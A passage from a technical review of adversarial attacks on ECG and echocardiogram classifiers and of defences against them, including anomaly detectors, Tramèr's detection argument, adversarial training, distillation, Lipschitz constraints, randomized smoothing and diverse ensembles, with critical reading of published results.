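The average runs over the samples i, and the detector raises an alarm when E is above the threshold. This method needs no examples of attacks, so it should depend less on any particular attack. But a high error can also be a sign of disease. *ArrythML* (2026) uses the same score to find arrhythmias on a wearable patch. Its autoencoder learns from normal beats, and it labels any beat with an error above a threshold as abnormal. A detector built the same way would flag many patients with heart disease, the people for whom the classifier is most useful. Training on every diagnosis would help, but there are few examples of rare arrhythmias.

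Ordinary reconstruction errors can also hide a small perturbation. In an example from *An Attention-Augmented VAE-BiLSTM Framework for Anomaly Detection in 12-Lead ECG Signals* (2025), the error on a normal ECG peaked at every QRS complex, although the overall score stayed below the threshold. Suppose an autoencoder's typical error on clean ECGs is 30 microvolts per sample, so E is 900, and an attacker adds a perturbation of 10 microvolts. If the autoencoder removes the perturbation completely, and the perturbation is uncorrelated with the usual errors, E rises by 10², to 1,000. The typical error is then 31.6 microvolts, about 5% higher, and ordinary differences between patients could easily be larger. If the autoencoder reproduces part of the perturbation, the rise is smaller.

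Wang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *RADAR*, therefore added two checks on the classifier's answer. They worked with intensive-care records, not ECGs. Each record had 19 measurements, such as heart rate, temperature and glucose, at 48 points in time, and the classifier predicted whether the patient would die. The detector computes three scores:

1. The size of the difference between the record and its reconstruction.
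2. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the classifier's answers to the record and to the reconstruction. It is 0 when the answers are the same and at most 0.69. If the answers are 90% and 20% risk of death, it is about 0.28.
3. The entropy of the answer to the reconstruction, −Σ p log p, which measures how undecided the classifier is. It is 0.06 when the two probabilities are 99% and 1%, and 0.69 when both are 50%.

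The detector flags a record if any one of the three scores crosses its threshold. Wang and colleagues set each threshold to flag 5% of clean records, so the three checks together could flag up to 15% of them, or about 14% if their false alarms were independent.

The detector caught more than 90% of the adversarial examples at the larger perturbation sizes and fewer at smaller ones. It clearly did better than MagNet, an earlier image detector that uses only the first two scores. The third score contributed the most, so the classifier's indecision about the rebuilt record was a better clue than the difference between the two records.

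Wang and colleagues also report that the system was more accurate under attack than the classifier was on clean records. This was possible because there were only two possible answers, so the system could switch to the other one when the detector raised an alarm. With four heart rhythms, an alarm would not show which of the other three was correct. Accuracy on clean records also rose slightly in some tests. The researchers suspect that the detector flagged some clean records the classifier had misread and that switching the answer corrected them, which would mean that an alarm can be useful even when nobody has tampered with the record.

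A whole intensive-care record contains 912 values and has no waveform, so we can't assume the 90% figure holds for ECGs. *ROAST* (2026) continues this work on medical time series such as blood glucose. It examines whether carefully choosing which patients to train on makes an anomaly detector miss fewer attacks, and whether this also helps against attacks other than the one used to choose the patients.

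### Detectors trained on altered heartbeats

In 2021, one research group built ECG-Adv-GAN and ECG-ATK-GAN, two networks that each classify heartbeats and mark altered ones. Both are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator makes artificial examples while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. "Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the generator and the discriminator, not to an attack on a classifier.

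ECG-Adv-GAN's generator makes slightly altered copies of real beats from the MIT-BIH arrhythmia collection. The discriminator gives each beat one of four labels and also classifies it as real or altered. In the detection test, half the beats were real and half came from the generator.

| Test beats | Altered beats caught | Real beats flagged |
|---|---|---|
| From patients also in the training data | 92.7% | 17.1% |
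| From new patients | 91.2% | 35.5% |

In the second row, which is closer to clinical use, the detector flagged more than a third of unaltered beats. The reported AUCs, 0.878 and 0.778, exactly match the accuracies, so they seem to describe a single threshold rather than the whole ROC curve. Comparing them with the AUCs for retina or skin images would be misleading.

All the altered beats in the test came from the network's own generator, which had also supplied the altered beats for training. They did not mislead the classifier that the detector was meant to protect. In the test on familiar patients, the classifier labelled 99.96% of altered normal beats correctly, compared with 99.28% of real ones. Other classifiers did much worse on the altered beats, so the beats might count as adversarial examples for those classifiers. The detection rate shows that the discriminator can often recognise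 beats altered by its own generator, but it is very weak evidence that the network would recognise PGD or SAP.

In *ECG-ATK-GAN*, Hossain, Kamran and colleagues (2021) altered beats with six established attacks, four white-box (including FGSM and PGD) and two black-box (including HopSkipJumpAttack). They trained the discriminator on clean and altered beats and gave it a separate output to indicate whether a beat had been attacked. But the paper reports no detection rate or false-alarm rate for that output. It reports only how accurately the network labelled the beats, which is evidence about resistance to attack rather than detection.

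All six attacks in the test were also in the training data. Accuracy on the MIT-BIH beats was 99.2% without an attack and at least 98.1% under the four white-box attacks, but 71.9% under HopSkipJumpAttack. The 71.9% figure overstates how many beats the network labelled correctly under that attack, which was about 44% across all four classes. The detailed results show that it recognised only 44.8% of normal beats, which made up 91% of the test. The higher figure is consistent with an average over four yes-or-no questions, one for each class. Under that method, a mislabelled beat counts as half correct because two of its four answers are still right.

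Hossain and colleagues also appear to have made the altered test beats before they finished training the network. If so, the attacks were aimed at an earlier version, and new attacks on the finished network might be more effective.

More recent work on ECGs includes detectors that do not need labelled attacks, such as the one in *Enhancing ECG Classification Robustness with Lightweight Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Filters* (2025). *Detection of Intelligent Tampering in Wireless Electrocardiogram Signals Using Hybrid Machine Learning* (2025) looks for edited stretches of less than a second. For echocardiograms, the closest work described so far is by Kabra and colleagues, who used internal features to predict misread scans. The same features might also expose an attack, but testing this would require attacked heart videos.

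### Is detection any easier than resistance?

Attackers who knew about the detectors protecting medical models have defeated them, and Wang and colleagues found that their own detector caught fewer examples of an attack designed to evade such detectors. A detector can be trained to withstand attacks on itself. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) does this for photographs and reports large improvements. Its method, RADAR, is unrelated to the method of the same name for health records.

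*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason to be careful with such results. It proves that the difference in difficulty between detecting attacks and building a classifier that resists them is smaller than it seems. Researchers often turn to detection because it seems easier, since a detector only has to notice a problem, not find the right answer.

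The proof treats the detector and classifier as one system that either accepts a recording and gives it a label, or rejects it. The system is robust at distance ε for a clean recording x if it meets two conditions. It accepts x and labels it correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε of x. From any such system, Tramèr builds a classifier that always gives a label and is robust at ε/2. When it receives a suspect recording, it works as follows:

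1. Run the original system. If it accepts the recording, return its label.
2. If it rejects the recording, search all recordings within ε/2 of the suspect one for any that the system accepts.
3. Return the label of the accepted recording.

Suppose ε is 20 microvolts and an attacker has changed no sample of x by more than 10. The search cannot fail, because the system accepts x, and x is within 10 microvolts of the suspect recording. The search may find a different recording first, but that one is also within 10 microvolts of the suspect recording at every sample, so it is within 20 of x. The system correctly labels every recording it accepts within that distance of x, so the label is correct. The same reasoning applies if the system accepts the suspect recording in the first step, since that recording is within 10 microvolts of x.

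Tramèr compares the argument to error-correcting codes, which add extra digits to a message so that a receiver can correct errors. If a sender writes 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, the receiver can detect up to two wrong digits or correct one.

The proof works for any distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two signals is never greater than the total distance through a third. The largest change at any one sample is such a measure. The smoothness measure of Chen and colleagues violates the inequality, because doubling a perturbation quadruples its smoothness value, but the square root of their measure satisfies it.

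The search is far too slow for this classifier to be used in a hospital. Even if each of 9,000 samples could only stay the same, rise by 10 microvolts or fall by 10, there would be 3⁹⁰⁰⁰ recordings to check, a number with more than 4,000 digits. Tramèr uses the classifier to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. If a detector has 90% robust accuracy at ε, then a slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy at ε/2 must also exist. That is easier to judge because researchers know much more about what classifiers can achieve.

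Tramèr applied this test to 14 published image detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. The table shows his figures for four detectors that use methods described above.

| Detection method | Images | Robust accuracy implied by the claim | Best known classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density with an uncertainty score | Small photographs | At least 43% | 36% |
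| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Handwritten digits | At least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Small photographs | At least 81% | 59% |
| Comparison before and after simplifying the image | Large photographs | At least 67% | 54% |

Tramèr thinks it more likely that stronger attacks would have defeated these simple tests than that the tests contained an unnoticed breakthrough, mainly because most of the papers tested a few fixed attacks and treated the result as if it covered all attacks. Other researchers had already broken many of the detectors.

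The argument does not prove any particular claim false. Human readers seem to be robust classifiers, so the existence of one is no surprise. Unlimited computing time might also make robustness easier, in which case a slow classifier could beat the known ones without a breakthrough. Tramèr concedes that this is unsettled, but points to evidence that robust classifiers are limited more by training data than by computing power. Detectors with a mathematical guarantee also fit his account. One guaranteed 37% accuracy against changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range, close to the 39% that a classifier guaranteed at 4/255.

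For medical images the test is less conclusive. Ma and colleagues report only AUCs, which usually cannot be converted into robust accuracy. The exception is the AUC of 1.000 for kernel density on retina images, which means that some threshold separated clean from attacked images almost perfectly. If that held for every possible attack of the same size, it would imply that a slow classifier could be about 91% accurate against attacks half that size, matching the original classifier's accuracy on clean images. The attacks needed only tiny perturbations, so such a classifier might be possible. The main doubt is whether the retina result would hold against attacks that the researchers did not try.

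### What a fair test must report

Tramèr encourages researchers to report one figure for the whole system: the share of recordings that it handles correctly whatever the attacker does within ε. A recording counts only if the system accepts and correctly labels the clean version, and rejects or correctly labels every altered version. If a paper gives separate error rates, they yield a minimum:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false-alarm rate + missed-attack rate + classifier's error rate)

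For ECG-Adv-GAN on new patients, the false-alarm rate was 35.5% and the missed-attack rate was 8.8%. The classifier's error rate was about 5%, so the minimum is about 51%. Even that figure applies only to beats from ECG-Adv-GAN's own generator. An AUC of 0.778 doesn't show any of this, so a paper should also report the false-alarm and missed-attack rates at a threshold fixed before the test.

Training, threshold setting and the final test should each use different patients. False alarms should be counted separately for each diagnosis, because a detector that flags one in twenty clean recordings overall might flag half of those with a rare arrhythmia. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1% requires about 300 clean recordings, even if the detector flags none of them.

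A paper should describe its attacks as fully as its detector. For ECGs, it should give the perturbation limit in microvolts and the share of attacks that changed the diagnosis when no detector was used, since catching an attack that would have failed anyway protects nobody. The test should cover several perturbation sizes, because detection usually changes with size, and include at least one kind of attack that was absent from training. SAP is an obvious choice for an ECG detector. The most important test is against an informed attacker who tries to fool the classifier and the detector together, because attacks on the classifier alone show only whether the detector can catch someone who does not know it is there. This test should preferably be run by people who built neither system.

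Researchers should also test the detector on recordings with random noise of the same size as the perturbation and on recordings with natural corruption, which in echocardiograms includes shadows, attenuation and poor probe angles. If the detector flags these recordings as often as attacks, it is measuring signal quality. Splitting frames from one echocardiogram clip between the training and test sets would make any detector look better than it is, because the frames look much alike.

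## Can training make a classifier resist attack, or admit doubt?

Training can make an ECG classifier much harder to fool with small perturbations, although its accuracy usually still falls as the attack gets stronger. Developers can also train several networks to work in different ways, so that disagreement between them warns that a recording may have been altered. Unlike most detectors, both approaches change the classifier itself.

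### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small on unaltered recordings. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even when an attacker has chosen the most harmful perturbation allowed. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

choose θ to minimise the average, over all recordings, of [the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed δ]

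The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimum outside them is the training. In practice, for each small batch of recordings, the training program runs PGD against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered recordings. It computes new adversarial examples for every batch because those made for the old weights may no longer work on the new ones.

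Suppose a network has two possible sets of weights. With set A, it gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 90% on a clean ECG and 1% after the worst perturbation, so the losses are 0.1 and 4.6. With set B, the probabilities are 82% and 55%, and the losses are 0.2 and 0.6. Ordinary training minimizes the loss on the clean ECG and so selects A, while adversarial training minimizes the loss after the worst perturbation and so selects B. Set B is less confident about the clean ECG but still gives the right diagnosis under attack.

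PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so this training protects best against the kind of perturbation that PGD finds. It is also slow. In *A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, Ma and Liang (2021) took about 2 hours to train a twelve-lead network normally and about 12 hours to train it adversarially with 20 attack steps per batch. They estimated that 100 steps would take 60 hours.

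The developer also has to choose an attack strength for training. Ma and Liang trained networks at several strengths on twelve-lead recordings from the 2018 Chinese competition (CPSC2018) and tested each on 450 recordings. They scaled each lead so that its largest value was 1. A strength of 0.01 is therefore 1% of the lead's tallest peak, or 10 microvolts if that peak is 1 millivolt. The table gives each network's accuracy.

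| Strength used in training | No attack | PGD at 0.01 | PGD at 0.05 | SAP at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 79.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 55.3% |
| 0.01 | 82.7% | 63.6% | 6.9% | 70.2% |
| 0.05 | 73.1% | 57.3% | 39.6% | 34.2% |
| 0.1 | 62.9% | 50.7% | 42.9% | 32.9% |

Training with attacks of strength 0.01 gave a lot of protection at that strength without lowering accuracy on clean recordings, but almost none at 0.05. Training at 0.1 protected better against strong attacks but lowered clean accuracy by 17 points.

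The last column shows that SAP did more damage than PGD to the networks trained at 0.05 and 0.1, although Ma and Liang call SAP the weaker attack and it was weaker against the network without adversarial training. Smoothing keeps a perturbation within the same limit, so PGD could have found every perturbation that SAP found. The PGD test therefore missed more damaging perturbations, and the 57.3% in the third row overstates that network's resistance. Its accuracy against the worst perturbation at 0.01 is at most 34.2%.

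Wiedeman and Wang found a much larger drop in clean accuracy on the same collection, from 80.3% to 58.4%, after adversarial training of their three-network ensemble. They attribute the drop to the networks' limited capacity to fit both the ordinary and the robust patterns in such long recordings. Ma and Liang's results suggest that the training procedure matters too. They gave clean and altered recordings equal weight, while Wiedeman and Wang's adversarial phase used only recordings altered at a strength of 0.025. Neither experiment separates the effect of network capacity from that of the training procedure.

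Adversarial training can also improve a classifier's performance on unaltered recordings. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* used it to detect an ejection fraction of 40% or less from children's ECGs. An ordinary network's AUC fell from 0.94 when trained on all the recordings to 0.88 when trained on 10% of them. Adversarial training on the same 10% brought the AUC to within 0.03 of the full-data result. Among children with pacemakers, the AUC for detecting an ejection fraction of 30% or less rose from 0.59 to 0.67. With all the data, adversarial training made little difference. The researchers tested the networks only on unaltered recordings, so these gains are not evidence of resistance to attack. The researchers suggest extending the method to echocardiograms but report no test on them, and the other defence experiments described here also used only ECGs.

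### Distillation, and who the attack was made for

Distillation trains a second network to reproduce the probabilities that a first network gives. For an ECG with some signs of atrial fibrillation (AF), the target might be 70% AF and 25% other rhythm, rather than simply AF. In defensive distillation the two networks have the same design, and a "temperature" T softens the probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + …]

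Here zᵢ is the network's raw score for diagnosis i. If two diagnoses score 4 and 0, their probabilities are 98% and 2% at T = 1, and 60% and 40% at T = 10. Raising T also shrinks the gradients, which should weaken attacks that rely on them. Wiedeman and Wang warn that defences that merely obscure the gradient have stopped only weak attackers.

In *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training* (2022), Shao, Fu and colleagues combined the two ideas by adding SAP examples to the training of both networks. They used the PhysioNet recordings and a 13-layer network, and trained each version five times. They generated some test attacks on an undefended network and others on the defended network itself. The table gives average accuracy under SAP. Jacobian regularisation penalises large gradients during training, and noise-to-signal regularisation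 is Ma and Liang's method.

| Training | Attack made on an undefended network | Attack made on the defended network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.6% | 42.6% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 76.8% | 42.2% |
| Defensive distillation | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| Noise-to-signal regularisation | 83.6% | 73.4% |
| Adversarial training | 85.5% | 80.4% |
| Adversarial distillation | 86.3% | 82.7% |

The paper does not list accuracy on clean recordings, but the percentage drops it reports imply 86–87% for every version.

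Jacobian regularisation appears to help against the ready-made adversarial examples in the middle column but gives no protection in the last column, where defensive distillation also loses most of its benefit. A developer who tested only with ready-made examples would have badly overestimated both methods. However, Shao and colleagues appear to have run defensive distillation at T = 1, where the temperature has no effect, so their result may not apply to distillation at higher temperatures.

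Adversarial distillation beat plain adversarial training by 2.3 points when the attack targeted the defended network. This gap is well beyond the variation between training runs (standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.7 points). But distillation trains two networks in sequence, and the researchers did not give plain adversarial training the same extra time. Most of the protection comes from the adversarial examples, since distillation without them reached only 50.8%.

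Both methods trained the network on SAP, the attack in the table, but also protected it against PGD. Adversarial distillation kept 81.2% accuracy when PGD targeted it directly, compared with 39.1% for the ordinary network. When Shao and colleagues raised the PGD limit from 5 to 25, accuracy fell at first and then levelled off. They take the high accuracy across this range as a sign of robustness. But the attack may explain the levelling off instead, because if it kept the paper's step length of 1, its 20 steps could not move any sample by more than 20, whatever the limit.

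The paper tested one black-box method, the boundary attack, and every defence classified about 88–92% of its examples correctly. These examples were generated against undefended networks, so the result shows how well they transfer to defended ones. For an attack run directly on the defended networks, the useful measure would be the distance between the adversarial ECG and the original, as with HopSkipJumpAttack, but the paper does not report it.

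### Limiting how much the scores can change

Noise-to-signal regularisation, the method that Ma and Liang proposed, starts from the linear argument for why tiny changes add up. For inputs very close to x, many common networks compute the score of the correct diagnosis as a weighted sum of the samples, plus a constant. If no sample changes by more than ε, the score z can change by at most ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. Dividing by the score gives an upper limit on the noise-to-signal ratio:

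R = ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) / |z|

The classifier in the earlier example has 9,000 weights of 0.0001 per microvolt and a score of 4.5. With an ε of 10 microvolts, a perturbation can change the score by up to 9, so R is 2 and the perturbation can reverse the diagnosis. It could not do so if training reduced the weights until R was below 1 without shrinking the score. Ma and Liang therefore add to the loss a penalty that grows with R. The calculation holds only while the network stays linear between x and x + δ, so a small R guarantees nothing about larger changes. The method doesn't require attacks during training, but it took about as long as adversarial training, 12 hours for the twelve-lead network.

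Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints*, built a limit into the network's design. A function g is Lipschitz with constant K if

‖g(a) − g(b)‖ ≤ K · ‖a − b‖

for any two inputs a and b. With K = 1, the output can never change by more than the input does. The researchers achieve this in the last stage of their network with units that compute

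u(x) = max(|x₁ − w₁|, |x₂ − w₂|, …, |xₙ − wₙ|) + b

Suppose a unit has inputs of 2 and 5, both weights are 1 and b is 0. The output is 4. If each input changes by up to 0.5, the output stays between 3.5 and 4.5. With 512 inputs, the output would still change by at most 0.5. The output of an ordinary unit that adds up 512 inputs with weights of 1 could change by up to 256, because the small changes accumulate.

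This limit applies only to the last stage, which receives 512 features from the earlier layers. Those layers have no such limit and could turn a 10-microvolt change into a large change in the features. To reduce that risk, Chen, Si and colleagues used a form of adversarial training and made the network learn which groups of features matter for each diagnosis and suppress the rest.

Both groups tested on single heartbeats from the MIT-BIH collection and on the CPSC2018 twelve-lead recordings. The table gives accuracy without an attack and under PGD with 100 steps.

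| Training | Heartbeats, no attack | Heartbeats, PGD at 0.1 | Twelve-lead, no attack | Twelve-lead, PGD at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 79.6% | 0.4% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 88.5% | 50.1% | 82.2% | 67.3% |
| Adversarial training | 91.2% | 64.7% | 82.7% | 63.6% |
| Noise-to-signal regularisation | 93.3% | 72.4% | 83.3% | 67.3% |
| Lipschitz design with adversarial training | 92.4% | 85.3% | 84.9% | 84.9% |

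The first four rows come from Ma and Liang, who used a different network design from the one in the last row. A strength of 0.1 is a severe test, since Ma and Liang say heartbeats become hard for a person to recognise above it. The equivalent point for the twelve-lead recordings is 0.01, where the noise becomes noticeable.

Noise-to-signal regularisation clearly beat adversarial training on heartbeats. On twelve-lead recordings the difference was under four points, which could be chance with 450 test recordings. Ma and Liang also chose the penalty weight using only 45 recordings, on which clean accuracy was 93% at a weight of 1.0, 73% at 0.9 and 67% at 1.1. Such erratic changes suggest luck in a single training run played a part.

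The twelve-lead network is not immune to attack, despite the 84.9% in the bottom right corner. In the same paper, a multi-step version of FGSM with the same limit of 0.01 lowered accuracy to 61.3%, so the network's worst-case accuracy at that limit is at most 61.3%. PGD could have used the same perturbations but did not find them. Other results also suggest that the gradient was a poor guide for this network. FGSM raised its accuracy to 86.7%, and SAP at ten times the usual strength raised it to 86.4%. An attack that raises accuracy has failed to find a harmful direction, which reveals little about how the classifier would cope with a better attack. The 85.3% for heartbeats is more believable because the different attacks gave similar results there.

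### Separating the heartbeat from the background

Causal physiological representation learning (CPR), which Jia and Liao proposed in December 2025, is meant to make the classifier depend only on the parts of the trace that carry the diagnosis. A mask marks the P wave, the QRS complex and the T wave. One part of the network summarises the marked segments, and another summarises the background. Training rewards the network for rebuilding the ECG from the two summaries, for keeping them unrelated, and for producing the same summary of the marked segments before and after a one-step attack.

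The scores below are F1 rather than accuracy, so they do not belong beside the figures above. They come from twelve-lead recordings in PTB-XL.

| Method | No attack | SAP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Median filter before the classifier | 0.796 | 0.541 |
| Denoising before the classifier | 0.801 | 0.384 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 |
| Adversarial training on SAP | 0.795 | 0.712 |

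CPR recovered a little over a third of the loss. Adversarial training recovered about two-thirds, with almost no effect on clean recordings. Jia and Liao treat it as an ideal case, because the networks were trained on the same attack used to test them, and they say it requires a prohibitive amount of computation. That objection is weak for this use, because adversarial training slows down development, by a factor of about six in Ma and Liang's experiment, but the finished network runs at normal speed in a hospital.

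Jia and Liao also offer a proof that CPR ignores perturbations, but it treats the network as linear and covers only perturbations that are zero everywhere inside the mask. An attacker can alter the P wave, the QRS complex and the T wave as easily as the background, and SAP doesn't avoid them. The proof therefore doesn't cover the most damaging perturbations. The abstract's claim that CPR matches the "certified robustness" of randomised smoothing is also misleading. The two methods had the same F1 score under one attack, but only randomised smoothing has a guarantee against all attacks up to a certain size.

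### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a recording and returns the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved how large a perturbation can be without changing this answer. The result applies to any classifier, including networks too large for other methods that offer guarantees.

The procedure has four steps, which *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) sets out:

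1. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to a small number of copies of the recording, classify them and note the most common diagnosis.
2. Classify a larger number of new noisy copies and count how many receive that diagnosis.
3. From the count, compute p, a cautious lower estimate of how often the diagnosis would appear among all possible noisy copies.
4. If p is above one half, return the diagnosis with a guaranteed radius R. Otherwise, decline to answer.

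The general formula, as *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (2024) gives it, is

R = (σ / 2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here p_A is the lower estimate for the most common diagnosis and p_B is an upper estimate for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, 90% of a normal distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations above its average, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. The runner-up can have at most the remaining share, 1 − p. Putting that into the formula gives the simpler rule for two classes:

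R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Suppose σ is 50 microvolts and the classifier reads 920 of 1,000 noisy copies as AF. With 95% confidence, the true share is at least about 0.9, so R is 50 × 1.28, or about 64 microvolts. No perturbation shorter than that can change the answer.

The 64-microvolt limit applies to the length of the whole perturbation, the square root of the summed squared changes. An attacker could reach it by changing one sample by 64 microvolts, or 41 samples (about a seventh of a second) by 10 microvolts each. If the perturbation is spread evenly over 9,000 samples, each can change by only 0.68 microvolts. Changing every sample by 10 microvolts gives a length of 10 × √9,000, or 949 microvolts, which is far outside the guarantee.

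More copies would not close this gap. If all of 100,000 noisy copies received the same diagnosis, the lower estimate of p at 99.9% confidence would be 0.99993, and R would be about 190 microvolts. More noise would raise R, but at p = 0.9 a radius of 949 microvolts needs a σ of about 740 microvolts, which would hide the P wave and much of the QRS complex. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several results that point to an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed classifiers. It also describes other kinds of noise that give guarantees over regions of other shapes, which might suit ECG perturbations better.

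A perturbation outside the radius may still fail. In Jia and Liao's test, smoothing raised the F1 score under SAP from 0.532 to 0.632, but this is an experimental result rather than a certified guarantee, and a stronger attack might lower the score. A large radius also does not show that a diagnosis is correct, since the classifier can give the same wrong answer throughout it. *Position* (2025), a paper on these methods, states more broadly in its subtitle that certified robustness does not yet imply security.

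Jia and Liao reject smoothing for live monitoring because each answer requires many runs of the network. The delay matters less for a single 30-second ECG that waits for a report anyway. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* extends smoothing from classification to segmentation, so a similar guarantee is possible in principle for heart ultrasound models that outline the left ventricle. But a video contains far more values than an ECG, so the same radius would allow an even smaller change at each pixel.

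### Three networks that work differently

With smoothing, a classifier can abstain when it classifies noisy copies of a recording inconsistently. An ensemble can abstain when its networks classify the same recording differently. This fails if an attack fools them all in the same way, and networks trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses. Wiedeman and Wang therefore tested two methods, separately and together, for training ensembles of three networks to use different features of the ECG.

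Decorrelation discourages a network from learning features that another network already has. The researchers train the first network normally and save its 64 final features for every training recording. While training the second, they repeatedly fit a linear regression that predicts one network's features from the other's. The share of the variation that the regression explains is R² (unrelated to the radius R), and the training loss gains a penalty of roughly

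−log(1 − R²)

The penalty is 2.3 when the regression explains 90% of the variation and 0.22 when it explains 20%. The third network must differ from the first two.

Training uses batches of 64 recordings, and a regression with 64 features and a constant can fit 64 recordings perfectly even if the two networks have nothing in common. Wiedeman and Wang avoid this problem by compressing the features to 32 random combinations before each regression. Decorrelation added about 10 minutes to the roughly 350 minutes needed to train each network.

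Frequency partitioning gives the networks different inputs. The first network receives the whole ECG. Two filters split the signal into complementary sets of frequencies, and each of the other networks receives one set. A perturbation confined to one set cannot reach the network that receives the other. The method adds almost no training time, but it can remove frequencies that a network needs for the diagnosis.

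### Measuring disagreement

The ensemble's diagnosis is the average of the three networks' probabilities. Its doubt score is the mutual information, which compares the entropy of that average with the average entropy of the separate answers:

I = H(average answer) − average of H(each answer), where H(p) = −Σ p log p

Suppose one model gives two diagnoses probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The average prediction is 0.5 and 0.5, with an entropy of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.20 nats, so the doubt score is the difference, 0.49 nats.

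The score measures only disagreement between the models, which is why the training methods matter so much. If an attack fools both models into outputting 0.05 and 0.95, their average equals each output and the score is 0. The score is also 0 if both output 0.5 and 0.5, even though those outputs favor neither diagnosis.

Wiedeman and Wang rescale the score using the lowest and highest values seen in training, and call an answer uncertain when its rescaled score exceeds a threshold. Their main measure, uncertainty accuracy, is the share of recordings on which the ensemble is either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain. They average it over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and report the result as an area under the curve. The table shows results under PGD on the PhysioNet recordings.

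| Ensemble | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, strength 10 | Accuracy, strength 50 | Uncertainty accuracy, no attack | Uncertainty accuracy, strength 10 | Uncertainty accuracy, strength 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8% | 66.8% | 2.8% | 81.7 | 66.4 | 17.5 |
| Decorrelated | 84.4% | 68.2% | 15.1% | 81.3 | 66.8 | 44.2 |
| Partitioned | 86.8% | 59.0% | 2.6% | 82.7 | 59.9 | 32.1 |
| Both methods | 85.6% | 59.0% | 5.6% | 81.1 | 63.5 | 67.7 |
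| Adversarially trained | 83.4% | 78.6% | 53.3% | 78.0 | 74.7 | 57.2 |

At strength 50, the combined method still gave the wrong diagnosis for more than 94% of recordings, but its advantage was that it marked many of them as uncertain. An ensemble that marked every recording as uncertain would score even higher under such an attack, but only about 15 on clean recordings. The combined method scored 81.1 on clean recordings, almost the same as the ordinary ensemble, so it had not simply become more uncertain about everything.

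At strength 10, the combined method did worse than the ordinary ensemble on both measures, and adversarial training was clearly the best. Performance against weaker perturbations matters because they are harder for a clinician to see. The combined method is most useful against attacks strong enough to fool nearly every network, and adversarial training against weaker ones.

The combined method also did better than the ordinary ensemble on twelve-lead recordings under attack. At a PGD strength of 0.05, its uncertainty accuracy was 61.8, compared with 32.8 for the ensemble. On clean recordings, both had a diagnostic accuracy of 80.3%, but the combined method's uncertainty accuracy was 71.5, compared with 77.9 for the ensemble. This means it showed more unnecessary doubt or made more confident mistakes on those recordings.

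Wiedeman and Wang compare their ordinary ensemble with the single network of Han and colleagues, whose diagnosis SAP changed in 74% of cases. They give the ensemble's error rate under SAP at strength 10 as 33.18%, but that figure matches their PGD results, and their SAP results give 31.07%. That rate also includes recordings the ensemble misread before the attack, which the 74% excludes. SAP seems to have changed roughly 18% of the ensemble's correct diagnoses, which is the figure to compare with 74%. Some of the difference may come from how each team ran the attack. When Shao and colleagues used SAP on a single network of the same design, with the same recordings and apparently at the same strength, its accuracy fell only by about half.

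For adversarial training on twelve-lead recordings, the results under PGD and SAP are identical to two decimal places on all four measures at all four attack strengths. Two different attacks would rarely produce identical results, so one set is probably a copying error.

### Did the attack try to hide the disagreement?

The attacks on the ensembles raised only the classification loss, which measures how wrong the diagnoses are, and did not target the doubt score. With four possible rhythms there are three wrong answers, so an attack can succeed while leading the networks to different mistakes, and the doubt score detects that disagreement. An informed attacker would try to make the networks agree on a wrong answer, which the paper does not test. The 67.7 therefore applies to an attacker who knows the networks' weights but ignores the warning system.

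The paper is also inconsistent about which networks the attacks targeted. One passage says they targeted the first network in each ensemble, while another describes an attack that switches to the next network at every step. If the attacks targeted only the first network, the others faced only attacks transferred from it. The near-zero accuracies at high attack strengths fit the switching attack better. But that attack split 20 steps among three networks, so each received only six or seven, whereas Ma and Liang used 100 steps against a single network.

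An ensemble that can decline to answer is both a classifier and a detector, so Tramèr's argument applies to it. His measure, the robust accuracy of the whole system, would be the fairest, but Wiedeman and Wang average over all thresholds instead.

DVERGE, an earlier way of making networks differ, shows how much the type of attack matters. It trains each network on examples altered to mislead the others, and its developers designed it to resist black-box attacks. Under Wiedeman and Wang's white-box attack at strength 50, its accuracy on the PhysioNet recordings was only 3.1%, about the same as with ordinary training.

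### Referring doubtful cases to clinicians

Wiedeman and Wang also simulated a clinic in which the ensemble handles the cases it is most certain about and clinicians read the rest. They ranked the recordings by doubt score, varied the share left to the ensemble, and counted the mistakes, assuming that clinicians always give the correct diagnosis.

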